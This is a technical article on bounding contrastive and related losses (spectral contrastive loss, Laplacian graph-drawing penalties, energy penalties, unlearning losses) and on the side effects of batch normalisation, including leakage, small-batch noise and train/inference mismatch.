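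The exact form of the push also matters. BAIR's *ContrastiveLoss*, a documentation page for the Caffe deep learning library, notes that the library's first version used $m-d^2$ instead of Hadsell and her co-workers' $(m-d)^2$, where $d$ is the distance. With $m=1$ and a factor of one half in front, both versions stop pushing at a distance of 1. But at a distance of 0.1, the published loss pushes with a slope of 0.9 and the early Caffe version with a slope of 0.1, and at 0.9 the slopes are swapped. The early version simply subtracts squared distances, with a cut-off, so it prevents divergence equally well but barely separates embeddings that have almost collapsed. Caffe keeps it as an option for older models.

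### The spectral contrastive loss

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, use no cut-off. They square the inner products of negative pairs:

$$L=-2\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{positive pairs}}z^{\top}z^{+}+\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{negative pairs}}\big(z^{\top}z^{-}\big)^2$$

Multiplying every embedding by $c$ multiplies the reward for positive pairs by $c^2$ and the penalty on negative pairs by $c^4$, so the penalty exceeds the reward when $c$ is large enough, unless the penalty is exactly zero.

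For one feature with mean zero and variance $P$, let $\rho$ be the correlation between two copies of an input. The mean product of a positive pair is $\rho P$. Two unrelated inputs have a mean squared product of $P^2$, so

$$L=-2\rho P+P^2$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the variance $P$ is $2(P-\rho)$. If $\rho$ is positive, the loss reaches its minimum of $-\rho^2$ at $P=\rho$, returns to zero at $P=2\rho$, and keeps rising after that.

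The stable feature in the two-feature example has $\rho=0.95$ and the unstable one $\rho=0.55$, so the spectral loss is lowest when their variances are 0.95 and 0.55. Using both gives a loss of $-0.90-0.30=-1.20$. Two outputs that both copy the stable feature can't get below −0.90, however they split the variance. The spectral loss therefore favours different features, whereas an attraction term after batch normalisation (BN) favours copies. The spectral loss also rewards a constant output, because an output of 1 for every input gives $-2+1=-1$, which is lower than any imperfectly stable feature can reach.

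The embedding size that minimises the loss is finite but not always small. In the earlier example with scores of 0.9 for the partner and 0.1 and −0.2 for the negatives, the scaled loss is $-1.8c^2+0.025c^4$, which is lowest at $c=6$. The closer the negatives are to right angles, the larger the best embedding size.

HaoChen and colleagues prove that the spectral loss has a lower bound by rewriting it, up to a constant, as the squared error of approximating a matrix with inner products of suitably weighted embeddings. The matrix has a row and a column for every possible altered image, and each entry records how often two of these images come from the same photograph, adjusted for how common each image is. A squared error can't be negative, so the loss can't fall below minus the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

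This bound covers the average over all possible images, with negatives drawn independently. It can fail for the loss on a batch or a finite training set, which leaves out the pairing of a photograph with itself. Suppose one photograph in a batch of 256 has an embedding of squared length $c^2$ and all the others have the zero vector. Every negative product is zero, and the loss is $-2c^2/256$, which falls without limit as $c$ grows. A real encoder is unlikely to single out one photograph. But if a batch has fewer photographs than the embedding has dimensions, all its embeddings can be at right angles, and the loss again falls without limit as they grow. HaoChen and his co-workers avoid the problem in their finite-sample guarantee by assuming a limit on the size of every output.

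This may be relevant to the run with 8,192 outputs in which Deng and his co-workers got NaN from the spectral loss. With the squared term, endless growth cannot keep lowering the loss averaged over all images, but it can in some batches. Even at the optimum, the mean squared length of an embedding is the sum of its features' correlations, which could reach the thousands with 8,192 outputs. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

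In their own experiments, HaoChen and colleagues didn't leave the size free either. They projected the embeddings to a ball of radius $\sqrt\mu$ and report that this improved performance. The choice of $\mu$ had a large effect on linear evaluation (in %), especially on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs:

| $\mu$ | CIFAR-10, 200 epochs | CIFAR-10, 800 epochs | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 epochs | Tiny-ImageNet, 800 epochs |
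|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.47 | 92.07 | 28.76 | 40.82 |
| 3 | 87.72 | 91.84 | 40.06 | 49.86 |
| 10 | 88.66 | 91.01 | 41.30 | 47.84 |

For embeddings whose norm is at the limit, the loss divided by $\mu$ is $-2\cos(z,z^{+})+\mu\cos^2(z,z^{-})$, averaged over pairs. The radius therefore sets the weight of the negative term. On Tiny-ImageNet after 800 epochs, the method beat the paper's reproduction of SimCLR with the best radius (49.86% against 48.12%) and was seven points behind it with the worst. On ImageNet, after 100 epochs with a batch size of only 384, it reached 66.97%, about the same as SimCLR's 66.5%.

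### How fast a penalty must grow

For the stable feature, the plain subtraction of squared distances is $-1.9P$. Adding a penalty with weight $b$ has very different results depending on how fast the penalty grows with the variance:

| Penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| $b\sqrt P$ | the loss still falls for ever, whatever the weight |
| $bP$ | the loss falls for ever if $b<1.9$, and the feature shrinks to zero if $b>1.9$ |
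| $bP^2$ | the best variance is $0.95/b$ |

Only the last penalty gives the feature a finite, nonzero size. With $b=1$, it turns the subtraction into the spectral loss for one feature. The best variance still depends on the weight, and rises to 95 when the weight is lowered to 0.01.

Weight decay is the penalty that most training runs already include, and it grows too slowly to help here. Suppose two layers in sequence multiply the stable feature by $w_a$ and then by $w_b$. The subtraction of distances becomes $-1.9\,w_a^2w_b^2$, while weight decay adds only $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(w_a^2+w_b^2)$. If both weights equal $w$, the total is

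$$-1.9\,w^4+\eta\,w^2$$

which has a turning point at $w^2=\eta/3.8$. Below that value the weights shrink to zero, and above it they grow without limit. For a typical weight decay of 0.0001, the turning point is at $w=0.005$, so any ordinary starting weights would diverge. A larger $\eta$ moves the turning point but never creates a stable size. Deeper networks make the mismatch worse, because the reward gains another factor of $w^2$ with each layer.

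BN requires no such comparison of growth rates and has no weight to tune. But it computes its constraint from one batch at a time, which can cause enough problems for constraints stricter than unit variance to make a penalty attractive.

### Orthonormality penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. It often helps to describe each state with features whose distances reflect how long it takes to get from one state to another. Map coordinates fail at this when there is a wall, since two points on opposite sides can be close together but many steps apart.

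Graph drawing treats the states as points in a network and gives consecutive states similar features. For features $f_1,\dots,f_d$, the objective is

$$G=\tfrac12\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{consecutive states }u,v}\;\sum_k\big(f_k(u)-f_k(v)\big)^2$$

This is an attraction term, so constant features would minimise it. To prevent that, graph drawing requires orthonormal features, meaning that each has a mean square of one and the mean product of any two is zero. The solution then spans the same space as the eigenvectors with the $d$ smallest eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes which states lead to which.

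One earlier method enforced the constraint with an orthonormalising layer. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, object that such a layer makes the features orthonormal only within a batch, not over the whole dataset, and needs large batches to be stable. In their preliminary experiments this kind of orthonormalisation often crashed the software with numerical errors. They therefore used a penalty:

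$$G+b\sum_{j,k}\Big(\operatorname{mean}\big[f_jf_k\big]-\delta_{jk}\Big)^2$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. Squaring an average from a small sample gives a result that is too large on average, because the noise gets squared too. Wu and colleagues avoid this by multiplying two estimates from independently drawn states $u$ and $v$. With $z_u$ and $z_v$ for the feature vectors of the two states, the penalty on one such pair is

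$$(z_u^{\top}z_v)^2-\|z_u\|^2-\|z_v\|^2+d$$

The squared inner product pushes the vectors of unrelated states towards right angles, and the two negative terms keep the vectors from shrinking to zero. The negative terms reward longer vectors only in proportion to the square of their length, while the penalty from the squared inner product grows with the fourth power.

Wu and his co-workers knew of no similar repulsive term in other methods, but it has since turned out to be closely related to the spectral contrastive loss. If consecutive states are the positive pairs, expanding the attraction term at $b=\tfrac12$ gives exactly half the spectral loss plus a constant. The same objective can therefore be derived either by turning a constraint into a penalty or from matrix approximation.

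The penalty has a cost that the hard constraint doesn't. For one feature with variance $P$, let $\lambda$ be the mean squared difference between consecutive states when the variance is one. The objective is then $\tfrac12\lambda P+b(P-1)^2$, which is lowest at

$$P=1-\frac{\lambda}{4b}$$

or at zero if that is negative. With $b=1$, the features from the two-feature example, with $\lambda=0.1$ and $0.9$, get variances of 0.975 and 0.775. With $b=0.2$ they get 0.875 and zero, so the second feature disappears. Only an infinitely large weight would satisfy the constraint exactly.

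### From any rotation to particular eigenvectors

Even the exact constraint leaves the features free to rotate. For example, if two outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have attraction losses of 0.1 and 0.9, replacing them with $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ gives losses of 0.5 and 0.5, so the total is still 1.0. A linear classifier would work equally well with either pair. But some reinforcement learning methods encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for moving along a single eigenvector, so they need each output to match one eigenvector rather than a mixture.

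Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, break the tie by giving the outputs decreasing weights. With weights 2 and 1, the original outputs cost $0.2+0.9=1.1$ and the rotated ones $1.0+0.5=1.5$. They prove that under the exact constraint, and if no two eigenvalues coincide, the only best solution within the space of the $d$ smallest eigenvectors is those eigenvectors in order, apart from their signs. In practice they too used a penalty. With ten features, the average similarity to the true eigenvectors (1 would be perfect) rose sharply:

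| Environment | Wu and colleagues' objective | Generalised objective |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with rooms | 0.239 | 0.991 |
| Grid maze | 0.220 | 0.962 |
| Continuous rooms | 0.239 | 0.963 |
| Continuous maze | 0.255 | 0.779 |

The low scores don't mean that the original objective failed on its own terms, because it never distinguished between rotations.

In *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023) found that the generalised version still depended heavily on the penalty weight. The best weight differed between environments, and very large weights worked badly with neural networks. Earlier researchers had tuned the settings by comparing the results with the true eigenvectors, which is impossible when those are unknown. Gomez, Bowling and Machado also proved that gradient descent with the earlier penalties cannot settle at a point that satisfies the constraint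 exactly.

Their remedy is an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a linear term for each constraint. For one feature, the objective becomes

$$\tfrac12\lambda P+\nu\,(P-1)+b\,(P-1)^2$$

The network minimises this as before, while a separate rule adds a small multiple of $P-1$ to the dual variable $\nu$ at every step. If the variance is too low, $\nu$ keeps falling and pushes the feature outwards harder. The process can settle only at $P=1$, where $\nu=-\lambda/2$. The quadratic penalty alone pushes only while the constraint is violated, so some violation must always remain to balance the attraction. The dual variables also give the eigenvalues, since each settles at a value proportional to one of them.

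Gomez and colleagues prevent rotation without using decreasing weights. They use stop-gradients, so that each output adjusts to the outputs before it but not to those after it. The penalty still needs a weight, $b$, but they prove that if the eigenvalues are distinct, the ordered eigenvectors are the only stable solution for any $b$ above 2.

They compared the two methods on 12 grid environments, using 60 random starts and, for the generalised objective, the weight that had worked best in three earlier environments. The generalised objective failed completely in the two smallest environments and partly in the two largest. The new method came close to the true eigenvectors in all but one environment, and it still did better than the generalised objective there. The difference between the methods was statistically significant in nine of the 12.

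However, the dual variables may not be responsible for the method's success. The method also raises $b$ during training. In a test on one maze, raising $b$ and using stop-gradients affected how well the network learned the eigenvectors, but removing the dual variables did not. Gomez and his co-workers suggest that dual variables may add stability in larger environments, but they didn't test this.

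### Penalties on energies

Some networks output a single number, so there is no embedding to normalise. For example, an energy-based model outputs an energy $E(x)$ for each input $x$, such as an image. The probability of $x$ is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, so inputs with low energy are more probable. Training minimises the loss $E(x^{+})-E(x^{-})$, which lowers the energy of real data $x^{+}$ and raises the energy of samples $x^{-}$ that the model generates.

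Adding 1,000 to every energy changes neither the loss nor the probabilities, so the loss does not constrain the overall level of the energies. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, found that the difference in energy between real data and samples stayed the same while the energies themselves fluctuated to numerically unstable values. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have only about seven significant digits, so at an energy of ten million, differences smaller than one are lost to rounding.

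Du and Mordatch added a weak penalty on the squared energies:

$$E(x^{+})-E(x^{-})+\alpha\big(E(x^{+})^2+E(x^{-})^2\big)$$

Write $\bar E$ for the average of the two energies and $g$ for the gap $E(x^{-})-E(x^{+})$. The loss is then

$$-g+2\alpha\bar E^2+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}g^2$$

The term in $\bar E$ keeps the energy level at zero. The term in $g$ gives the loss a lower bound, because the reward for a wider gap grows linearly while the penalty grows quadratically. If the two energies could take any value, the best gap would be $1/\alpha$. During training, the model keeps generating new samples wherever the energy is low, which also helps keep the gap from growing if the sampling is good enough.

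The penalty can conflict with other uses of the same outputs. *M-EBM* (Yang and Ji, 2023) uses image classifiers that also serve as energy-based models. Each classifier computes a score for each class, and its energy is minus the log-sum-exp of the scores (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials). Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the predicted class probabilities, so the classifier can use the level of the scores to represent the energy. Yang and Ji found that the squared penalty didn't work with this energy. They explain that it pushes the class scores towards equality, while classification pushes up the correct class's score.

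That explanation seems incomplete. Scores of 0, −10 and −10 have an energy of almost exactly zero, yet they give the first class a probability above 99.99%. The penalty therefore allows confident classification in principle, and the difficulty must arise during training. Yang and Ji solved it by computing the energy in a separate output layer and penalising only that output. The penalty evidently does not remove the need for good samples, because their model without class labels still diverged on CIFAR-10 when it used one sampling step per sample, though not with two or more.

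### The log-sum-exp penalty

In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, InfoNCE leaves a similar flat direction in the scores, but the arbitrary term can differ for each question. A question here is a state and an action, and the candidates are possible future states. Suppose the correct scores for reaching a goal are 1 after action A and 2 after action B. If training happens to add 3 to all of A's scores, the loss stays the same, but A now scores 4 and the agent wrongly chooses it over B.

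The remedy is to add the squared log-sum-exp of each question's scores to the loss, with a weight of 0.01:

$$0.01\,\Big(\log\sum_j e^{s_j}\Big)^2$$

Raising all the scores by 3 raises the log-sum-exp by 3. The penalty is lowest when the log-sum-exp is zero, so the scores for every question are set to the same level and the agent can compare actions. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2 have a log-sum-exp of 1.48. Subtracting 1.48 from each score brings the penalty to zero without changing the softmax.

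This penalty doesn't limit the spread of the scores. Scores of 0, −100 and −100 also have a log-sum-exp of zero, so they incur no penalty, but the decoupled loss is already at −99.3 and can fall further. InfoNCE doesn't need protection against this because it has a lower bound. In a loss without one, the log-sum-exp penalty would fix the overall level of the scores, but the features could still diverge. A squared penalty on every score, like the one on energies, would limit both the level and the spread.

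A different loss can make the penalty unnecessary. The main version of the goal-reaching method classifies each pair separately as positive or negative, without a softmax. Raising all the scores then increases the loss on negative pairs, so the best scores have no arbitrary offset. This version uses raw inner products, and normalising the embeddings or learning a temperature reduced its performance.

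Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, made the opposite choice for the related task of rewarding an agent for reaching states that are hard to predict. They trained with InfoNCE on unit-length embeddings and learned the temperature. They describe the log-sum-exp penalty as necessary for control, citing earlier work. Unit length can't entirely replace the penalty, because if the score is minus the Euclidean distance, its level can still vary from one action to another between −2 and 0, before division by the temperature.

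### Unlearning in language models

The missing lower bound also appears when developers try to make a language model forget part of its training data. Gradient ascent does this by minimising the log-probability of the unwanted text, which goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that the model soon loses its other abilities too and produces gibberish. They propose the loss

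$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the current probability of the text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As in InfoNCE, the 1 inside the logarithm keeps the loss above zero, and removing it gives back gradient ascent. It also makes the gradient fade. With $\beta=1$, a text whose probability has fallen to 1% of its original value gets only 2% of the gradient that it would get under gradient ascent. With $\beta=0.1$ it still gets 77%, so a small $\beta$ offers little protection.

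*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the greater stability to the lower bound, but a bounded loss can still have no finite optimum. Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights of a simple classifier diverge under both losses, growing linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under their loss. On a benchmark of invented author biographies, their loss, combined with a term for retaining other knowledge, was the only method to forget 10% of the data convincingly while largely preserving the model's abilities. They had to raise the weight of the retention term to 5 to forget half of the data, and to 12 to forget 90%.

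## Side effects of batch statistics on training

Batch normalisation (BN) bounds a contrastive loss without a penalty weight to tune, but it makes each input's output depend on the rest of the batch. This dependence can reveal the answer to the training task, and it adds noise in small batches. It disappears when the trained network processes one input at a time.

### How the batch gives away the answer

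Large batches don't fit on one processor, so engineers split them over many devices, and a standard BN layer computes its mean and variance separately on each. SimCLR processes both copies of a photograph on the same device, so they are normalised with the same statistics, while most of the negatives are normalised with statistics from other devices. Chen and colleagues warn that the network can use this leaked information to make better predictions without learning better features.

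BN in an image network averages over positions as well as images. Wherever a feature is zero before BN, it becomes $-\mu/\sigma$ afterwards, the same value for every image on the device. If the mean is 0.50 on one device and 0.60 on another, and the standard deviation is 1 on both, later layers receive −0.50 or −0.60 at those positions. Across hundreds of features, such values could give the network one way to identify the device.

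A network can greatly lower its loss by recognising which processor core handled a photograph. In one set-up, Chen and colleagues spread 4,096 photographs over 128 cores, or 32 per core, with two views of each photograph. If batch statistics were computed separately on each core, a network that recognised only the core could narrow 8,191 candidates down to 63. Guessing among those 63 gives an InfoNCE loss of about 4.1, compared with 9.0 for guessing among all 8,191.

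*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), which introduced MoCo, reports that with ordinary BN the model easily found a low-loss solution but didn't learn good features, and suggests that leaked information may be the cause. Such leaks can also occur on a single device. In van den Oord and colleagues' contrastive predictive coding (CPC), a network predicts one part of an input from others, and all the parts share batch statistics. The second CPC paper, *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019), found that BN made the features of large models worse. *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (2020) reports that in speech, BN leaked information between past and future parts of a recording, which made the task trivial and training unstable.

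The clearest measurements come from image classification. *Batch Renormalization* (Ioffe, 2017) trained a network on batches of 32 containing two images from each of 16 classes, a pairing similar to that in a contrastive batch. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 67%, compared with 78.3% when training images were drawn independently. It recovered to 76.5% when the test batches also contained pairs and the network used their batch statistics. The network had evidently learned to use each image's counterpart to help classify it. Splitting each training pair between two half-batches, each with its own statistics, raised ordinary test accuracy to 77.4%.

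### Closing the leak

Chen and colleagues pool the mean and variance over all devices. Every copy then has the same statistics, so the network can't use them to tell which copies belong together. Pooling requires communication between devices at every BN layer, and the code is easy to get wrong. Wu and Johnson (2021) report in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* that PyTorch's version, added in March 2019, computed incorrect gradients until April 2020.

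MoCo has two encoders, one for each copy of a photograph. Instead of pooling statistics, it shuffles the second encoder's images across the devices before encoding them, then restores the original order. Batch normalisation therefore usually uses statistics from different sets of images for the two copies of a photograph. Shuffling requires fewer exchanges between devices than pooling, but each exchange moves more data.

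The usual shuffling didn't work for *GraphMoco* (2023), which compares pieces of compiled software represented as graphs. Graph networks merge all the graphs in a batch into one large graph before encoding, so the shuffle came too late and the network kept exploiting the batch statistics. Shuffling earlier, while the data loader assembled the batch, solved the problem.

Wu and Johnson compared pooling and shuffling in an object detector, whose last stage examines many regions of the same photograph. With one photograph per device, all the regions in a normalised batch are related:

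| BN in the last stage during training | Average precision of the boxes |
|---|---|
| one photograph per device | 30.7 |
| two photographs per device | 40.1 |
| one per device, regions shuffled between devices | 41.7 |
| statistics pooled over all devices | 41.7 |
| no normalisation | 41.1 |

All these scores use running averages at test time. The network in the first row reached 41.5 when it could use the statistics of the test photograph instead, so it had learned, but in a way that relied on the other regions.

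Layer normalisation removes the leak because it uses no values from other inputs. In the second CPC paper, layer normalisation recovered much of BN's training efficiency and raised accuracy by 2%. The speech model used a channel-wise normalisation that also shares no statistics across a recording.

Another option, for methods with a branch that receives no gradients, is to normalise that branch with running averages instead of batch statistics, so that its outputs don't depend on the rest of the current batch. Wu and Johnson credit this option to two earlier papers. Using running averages this way causes problems in a branch that does receive gradients.

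### Noise in small batches

A batch gives only an estimate of a feature's mean and variance. For $B$ independent values with variance $\sigma^2$ and kurtosis $\kappa$, Wu and Johnson give the variance of the unbiased estimate of $\sigma^2$, which divides by $B-1$, as

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{B}\left(\kappa-1+\frac{2}{B-1}\right)$$

A Gaussian has $\kappa=3$, which reduces this to $2\sigma^4/(B-1)$. The typical relative error is therefore $\sqrt{2/(B-1)}$. The mean has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt B$:

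| Inputs normalised together | Error of the variance | Error of the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141% | 0.71 |
| 8 | 53% | 0.35 |
| 32 | 25% | 0.18 |
| 256 | 9% | 0.06 |

In a batch of eight inputs, replacing the other seven can easily move an embedding by a third of a standard deviation along each feature. Batch statistics are even noisier for features with rare, large values. The mostly-zero features that remained after whitening had a kurtosis of 50, which gives a 44% error even with 256 inputs.

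Inside an image encoder, each image contributes values from many positions to each batch average, although values at neighbouring positions are correlated. The projection head comes after the network has averaged over positions, so it receives only one value per feature from each image. The table therefore applies most directly to the head.

Some noise in batch statistics does no harm, at least in classification. Wu and Johnson trained ResNet-50 networks on 1,024 images per step but normalised them in groups ranging in size from 2 to 1,024. Groups of 32 to 128 gave the lowest validation error. Smaller groups made the training data harder to fit, while larger ones lost some of the noise that helps a network generalise. Ioffe found that reducing the group size from 32 to 4 lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 74.2%, even after more training steps.

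These results suggest that noise alone does not explain BYOL's drop in accuracy at a batch size of 64, which its developers attributed mainly to BN. At 64 inputs the variance estimate has an error of about 18%, and Wu and Johnson found groups of that size among the best for classification. However, they kept the total batch at 1,024, whereas BYOL's total batch shrank too, and noise in BYOL also affects the targets.

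Small batches can also hurt contrastive losses by providing fewer negatives. Beitollahi and colleagues point out that the lower bound InfoNCE gives on the mutual information between two copies can't exceed $\log B$, where $B$ is the batch size. This limit is 5.5 for 256 inputs and 2.1 for 8, regardless of the normaliser.

### One network in training, another in use

After training, running averages $\mu$ and $\sigma$ replace the batch values $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$. Ioffe relates the two outputs by

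$$\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}=r\,\frac{h-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}+d,\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma},\quad d=\frac{\mu_B-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In the three-input table, the first feature has a batch mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so input A's value of 3 becomes −0.71 during training. If the running mean is 5 and the running standard deviation is 2, the same value becomes −1 at inference. Later layers then receive values on a different scale from those they trained on, and the errors build up with depth.

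The lag of running averages that Pacchiardi and Dutta warned about can be large. Wu and Johnson trained a classifier with 8,192 images per step and tested it after 30 of 100 epochs. Its error was 52.8% with running averages but 39.4% with statistics recomputed from the current network. By the end of training, the errors were 24.0% and 23.7%. Recomputing needs only 1,000 to 10,000 images, and doing it once per epoch adds an estimated 0.5% to training compute. A poor score partway through a contrastive run may come from stale averages rather than poor features.

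In methods that discard the projection head, a mismatch inside the head doesn't affect the final features, but BN layers in the encoder still cause a mismatch.

Normalising by running averages during training as well would seem to solve the problem, but it removes the constraint on feature size. Take the stable feature from the two-feature example, with weight $w$ and a running standard deviation $s$. The plain subtraction of distances is then

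$$L=-1.9\,\frac{w^2}{s^2}$$

If $s$ is fixed, the loss falls without limit as $w$ grows. Engineers sometimes freeze BN's statistics late in training, and Wu and Johnson found that this helped classifiers trained with very small normalisation batches. With a loss that has no lower bound, however, freezing the statistics would make training diverge again.

Now suppose that $s$ is updated to equal $w$ after every step. The loss returns to −1.9 each time, but the gradient is computed with $s$ held constant, so each update still increases $w$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the increase is $0.38/w$ per step. Starting from 1, $w$ reaches about 87 after 10,000 steps and keeps growing. True BN avoids this because its gradient includes the rise in standard deviation that a larger $w$ causes.

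Ioffe describes the same conflict in deep networks, where training with running averages alone makes the model "blow up". Gradient steps enlarge the weights or biases, and the normalisation then cancels the effect on the loss. (A branch without gradients takes no such steps, so it can use running averages safely.)

His remedy, batch renormalisation, standardises with the batch statistics and then applies the correction $r$ and $d$ from the formula above. Unless the correction reaches its size limits, the output equals what the running averages would give. The backward pass treats $r$ and $d$ as constants but still sends the gradient through the batch mean and standard deviation. The gradient therefore keeps BN's projection and has no component that would stretch or shift a feature. Training starts with ordinary BN and gradually allows larger corrections, because allowing them too early sometimes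 made the loss jump.

On the paired batches, batch renormalisation reached 78.5%, the same as on independent batches. With groups of 4 it reached 76.5%, better than BN but below the result for groups of 32. Ioffe tested only classification, but in a contrastive method batch renormalisation should also weaken the leak between partners, since each output depends almost entirely on its own input.

### Longer weights and slower learning

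If we ignore $\epsilon$, BN makes the loss independent of the length of the weight vector $w$ that produces a feature. Training steps therefore lengthen $w$ and lower the effective learning rate, which is $\gamma/\|w\|^2$ for a learning rate of $\gamma$, just as they do for raw embeddings under cosine similarity. With BN, this affects the weights of every layer that BN follows.

Weight decay offsets the growth. If $G$ is the gradient's length when $\|w\|=1$, each step adds $\gamma^2G^2/\|w\|^2$ to the squared length. A decay of $\eta$ also shrinks $w$ by a factor of $1-\gamma\eta$ at each step, which removes about $2\gamma\eta\|w\|^2$. Growth and shrinkage balance when

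$$\|w\|^4=\frac{\gamma G^2}{2\eta},\qquad\text{angle per step}=\sqrt{2\gamma\eta}$$

For example, let $\gamma=0.1$, $\eta=0.0001$ and $G=1$, with weights that start at length 1. Without weight decay, the length reaches 6.7 after 100,000 steps, and the effective learning rate has dropped from 0.1 to 0.0022 and is still falling. With weight decay, the length settles near 4.7 and the effective rate near 0.0045. Each step then turns the weights by about a quarter of a degree.

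The final angle doesn't depend on the gradient's size $G$, so only the learning rate and weight decay determine how fast the direction changes. Shortening the weights in a layer followed by BN doesn't change what the network computes, so weight decay in these layers mainly controls the speed of learning. In practice, $G$ varies during training, so the balance keeps shifting.

The growth depends on the step size. If we halve the learning rate and double the number of steps, each step adds a quarter as much to $\|w\|^4$, so the total growth halves. In the limit of infinitely small steps the growth vanishes, which agrees with Tian's proof for unit-length and layer normalisation. But divergence under an unbounded loss happens however small the steps are.

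### Parts of the loss that BN hides

The projection that removes the reward for larger features can also remove useful signals. If every input in a batch has the same loss formula, BN prevents the encoder from receiving any gradient from the linear part or from each feature's own quadratic part, as shown in the derivation of the projection.

*Batch Normalization Is Blind to the First and Second Derivatives* confirms this with random polynomials as losses for a small network. Dropping the linear or the quadratic term changed the encoder's gradient by less than one part in a million, while dropping the cubic term changed it by 51% on average. For products of two features, BN removes the part that comes from the correlation between them, which can be large. In variants of AlexNet and LeNet, two older image classifiers, the gradient of this part was 67% to 85% as long as the whole gradient of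 the product terms.

The result applies most strongly when all inputs have the same loss, for example when every image in a batch has the same label. When the labels differ, BN removes only the signal that the losses share. Contrastive losses are closer to this second case because each input has its own partner. The attraction term $-u\,u^{+}$ has slope $-u^{+}$ in $u$. If BN also normalises the partners, these slopes average to zero, so BN has no shared linear signal to remove.

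The paper also looks for practical harm, first in generative models trained on handwritten digits, where every image has the same loss formula. A model with BN had trouble telling real digits from blends of two digits, whereas one with layer normalisation usually assigned the real digits a much higher likelihood. In image classifiers trained so that each batch contained a single class, features clustered poorly by class with BN and much better with layer normalisation. When each batch mixed classes, the networks with BN also formed good clusters.

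These experiments don't isolate the effect of the hidden derivatives. Single-class batches have unusual means and variances, so the switch to running averages could also have degraded the BN features. The paper notes that BN's learned scale can recover some of the linear signal, and that the problem doesn't always damage training. For contrastive learning on mixed batches, leakage is the better documented problem.

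### Training that depends less on the batch

Some methods try to prevent collapse without relying on the batch. MoCo stores embeddings from earlier steps, so even a small batch can have thousands of negatives, but it needs a second encoder and the stored embeddings can become outdated. The feature-wise loss of Beitollahi and colleagues has the same number of candidates at any batch size, but its standardising step still relies on noisy batch statistics.

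IConE, the method of Almpanakis and Kreshuk, goes further with its learned vector for each training image. Its loss pulls the copies of an image towards each other and towards that image's vector, with all of them scaled to unit length. A third term keeps the vectors of different images apart:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\;\max(0,\cos_{ij})^2$$

The term has no effect on vectors at right angles or further apart.

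Almpanakis and Kreshuk compared methods on six collections of 3D medical images. The table gives nearest-neighbour accuracy (in %, with all classes weighted equally) at three batch sizes:

| Method | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 49.9 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| MoCo v2 | 50.8 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| VICReg | 50.8 | 55.9 | 59.1 |
| BYOL | 54.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| DINO | 55.8 | 57.7 | 57.4 |
| DIET | 55.6 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
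| IConE | 63.6 | 63.3 | 62.5 |

Batch size also has little effect on DIET, which treats every training image as its own class, but DIET scores well below IConE. On 2D medical images, IConE's linear accuracy was 73% to 74% with one image per batch and 75% to 76% with 32.

BN noise can't be the whole reason the other methods did worse with small batches, because they also did worse on the 2D images, where the encoder was a vision transformer, which normally uses layer normalisation instead of BN. IConE may not remove batch statistics from the network either, since its 3D encoder follows the standard ResNet-18, which contains BN.

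The comparison favours the setting IConE was designed for. The datasets are small, and the other methods ran with default settings that were not tuned for tiny batches. VICReg was the most accurate method on the 2D images at larger batch sizes, and Almpanakis and Kreshuk accept that standard methods may perform better when very large batches are feasible.

IConE's memory use also grows steeply with dataset size, because the third term compares every pair of vectors in its table. At a batch size of 4, peak memory is 2.2 GB for 5,000 images but 637 GB for 100,000. Replacing the term with SIGReg, the regulariser from LeJEPA, cuts the 637 GB to 6.9 GB and changes accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

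It is unclear how many of the largest current models still have BN in their contrastive heads. Most models that embed pictures and text together compare them by cosine similarity, so they don't need BN to bound the loss, although their heads could still use it in an earlier layer. DINO, whose successors are general-purpose vision models, subtracts a running average of the batch mean, which is only the centring half of BN. Some research methods still standardise over the batch, including EBReg and the feature-wise loss of Beitollahi and colleagues.
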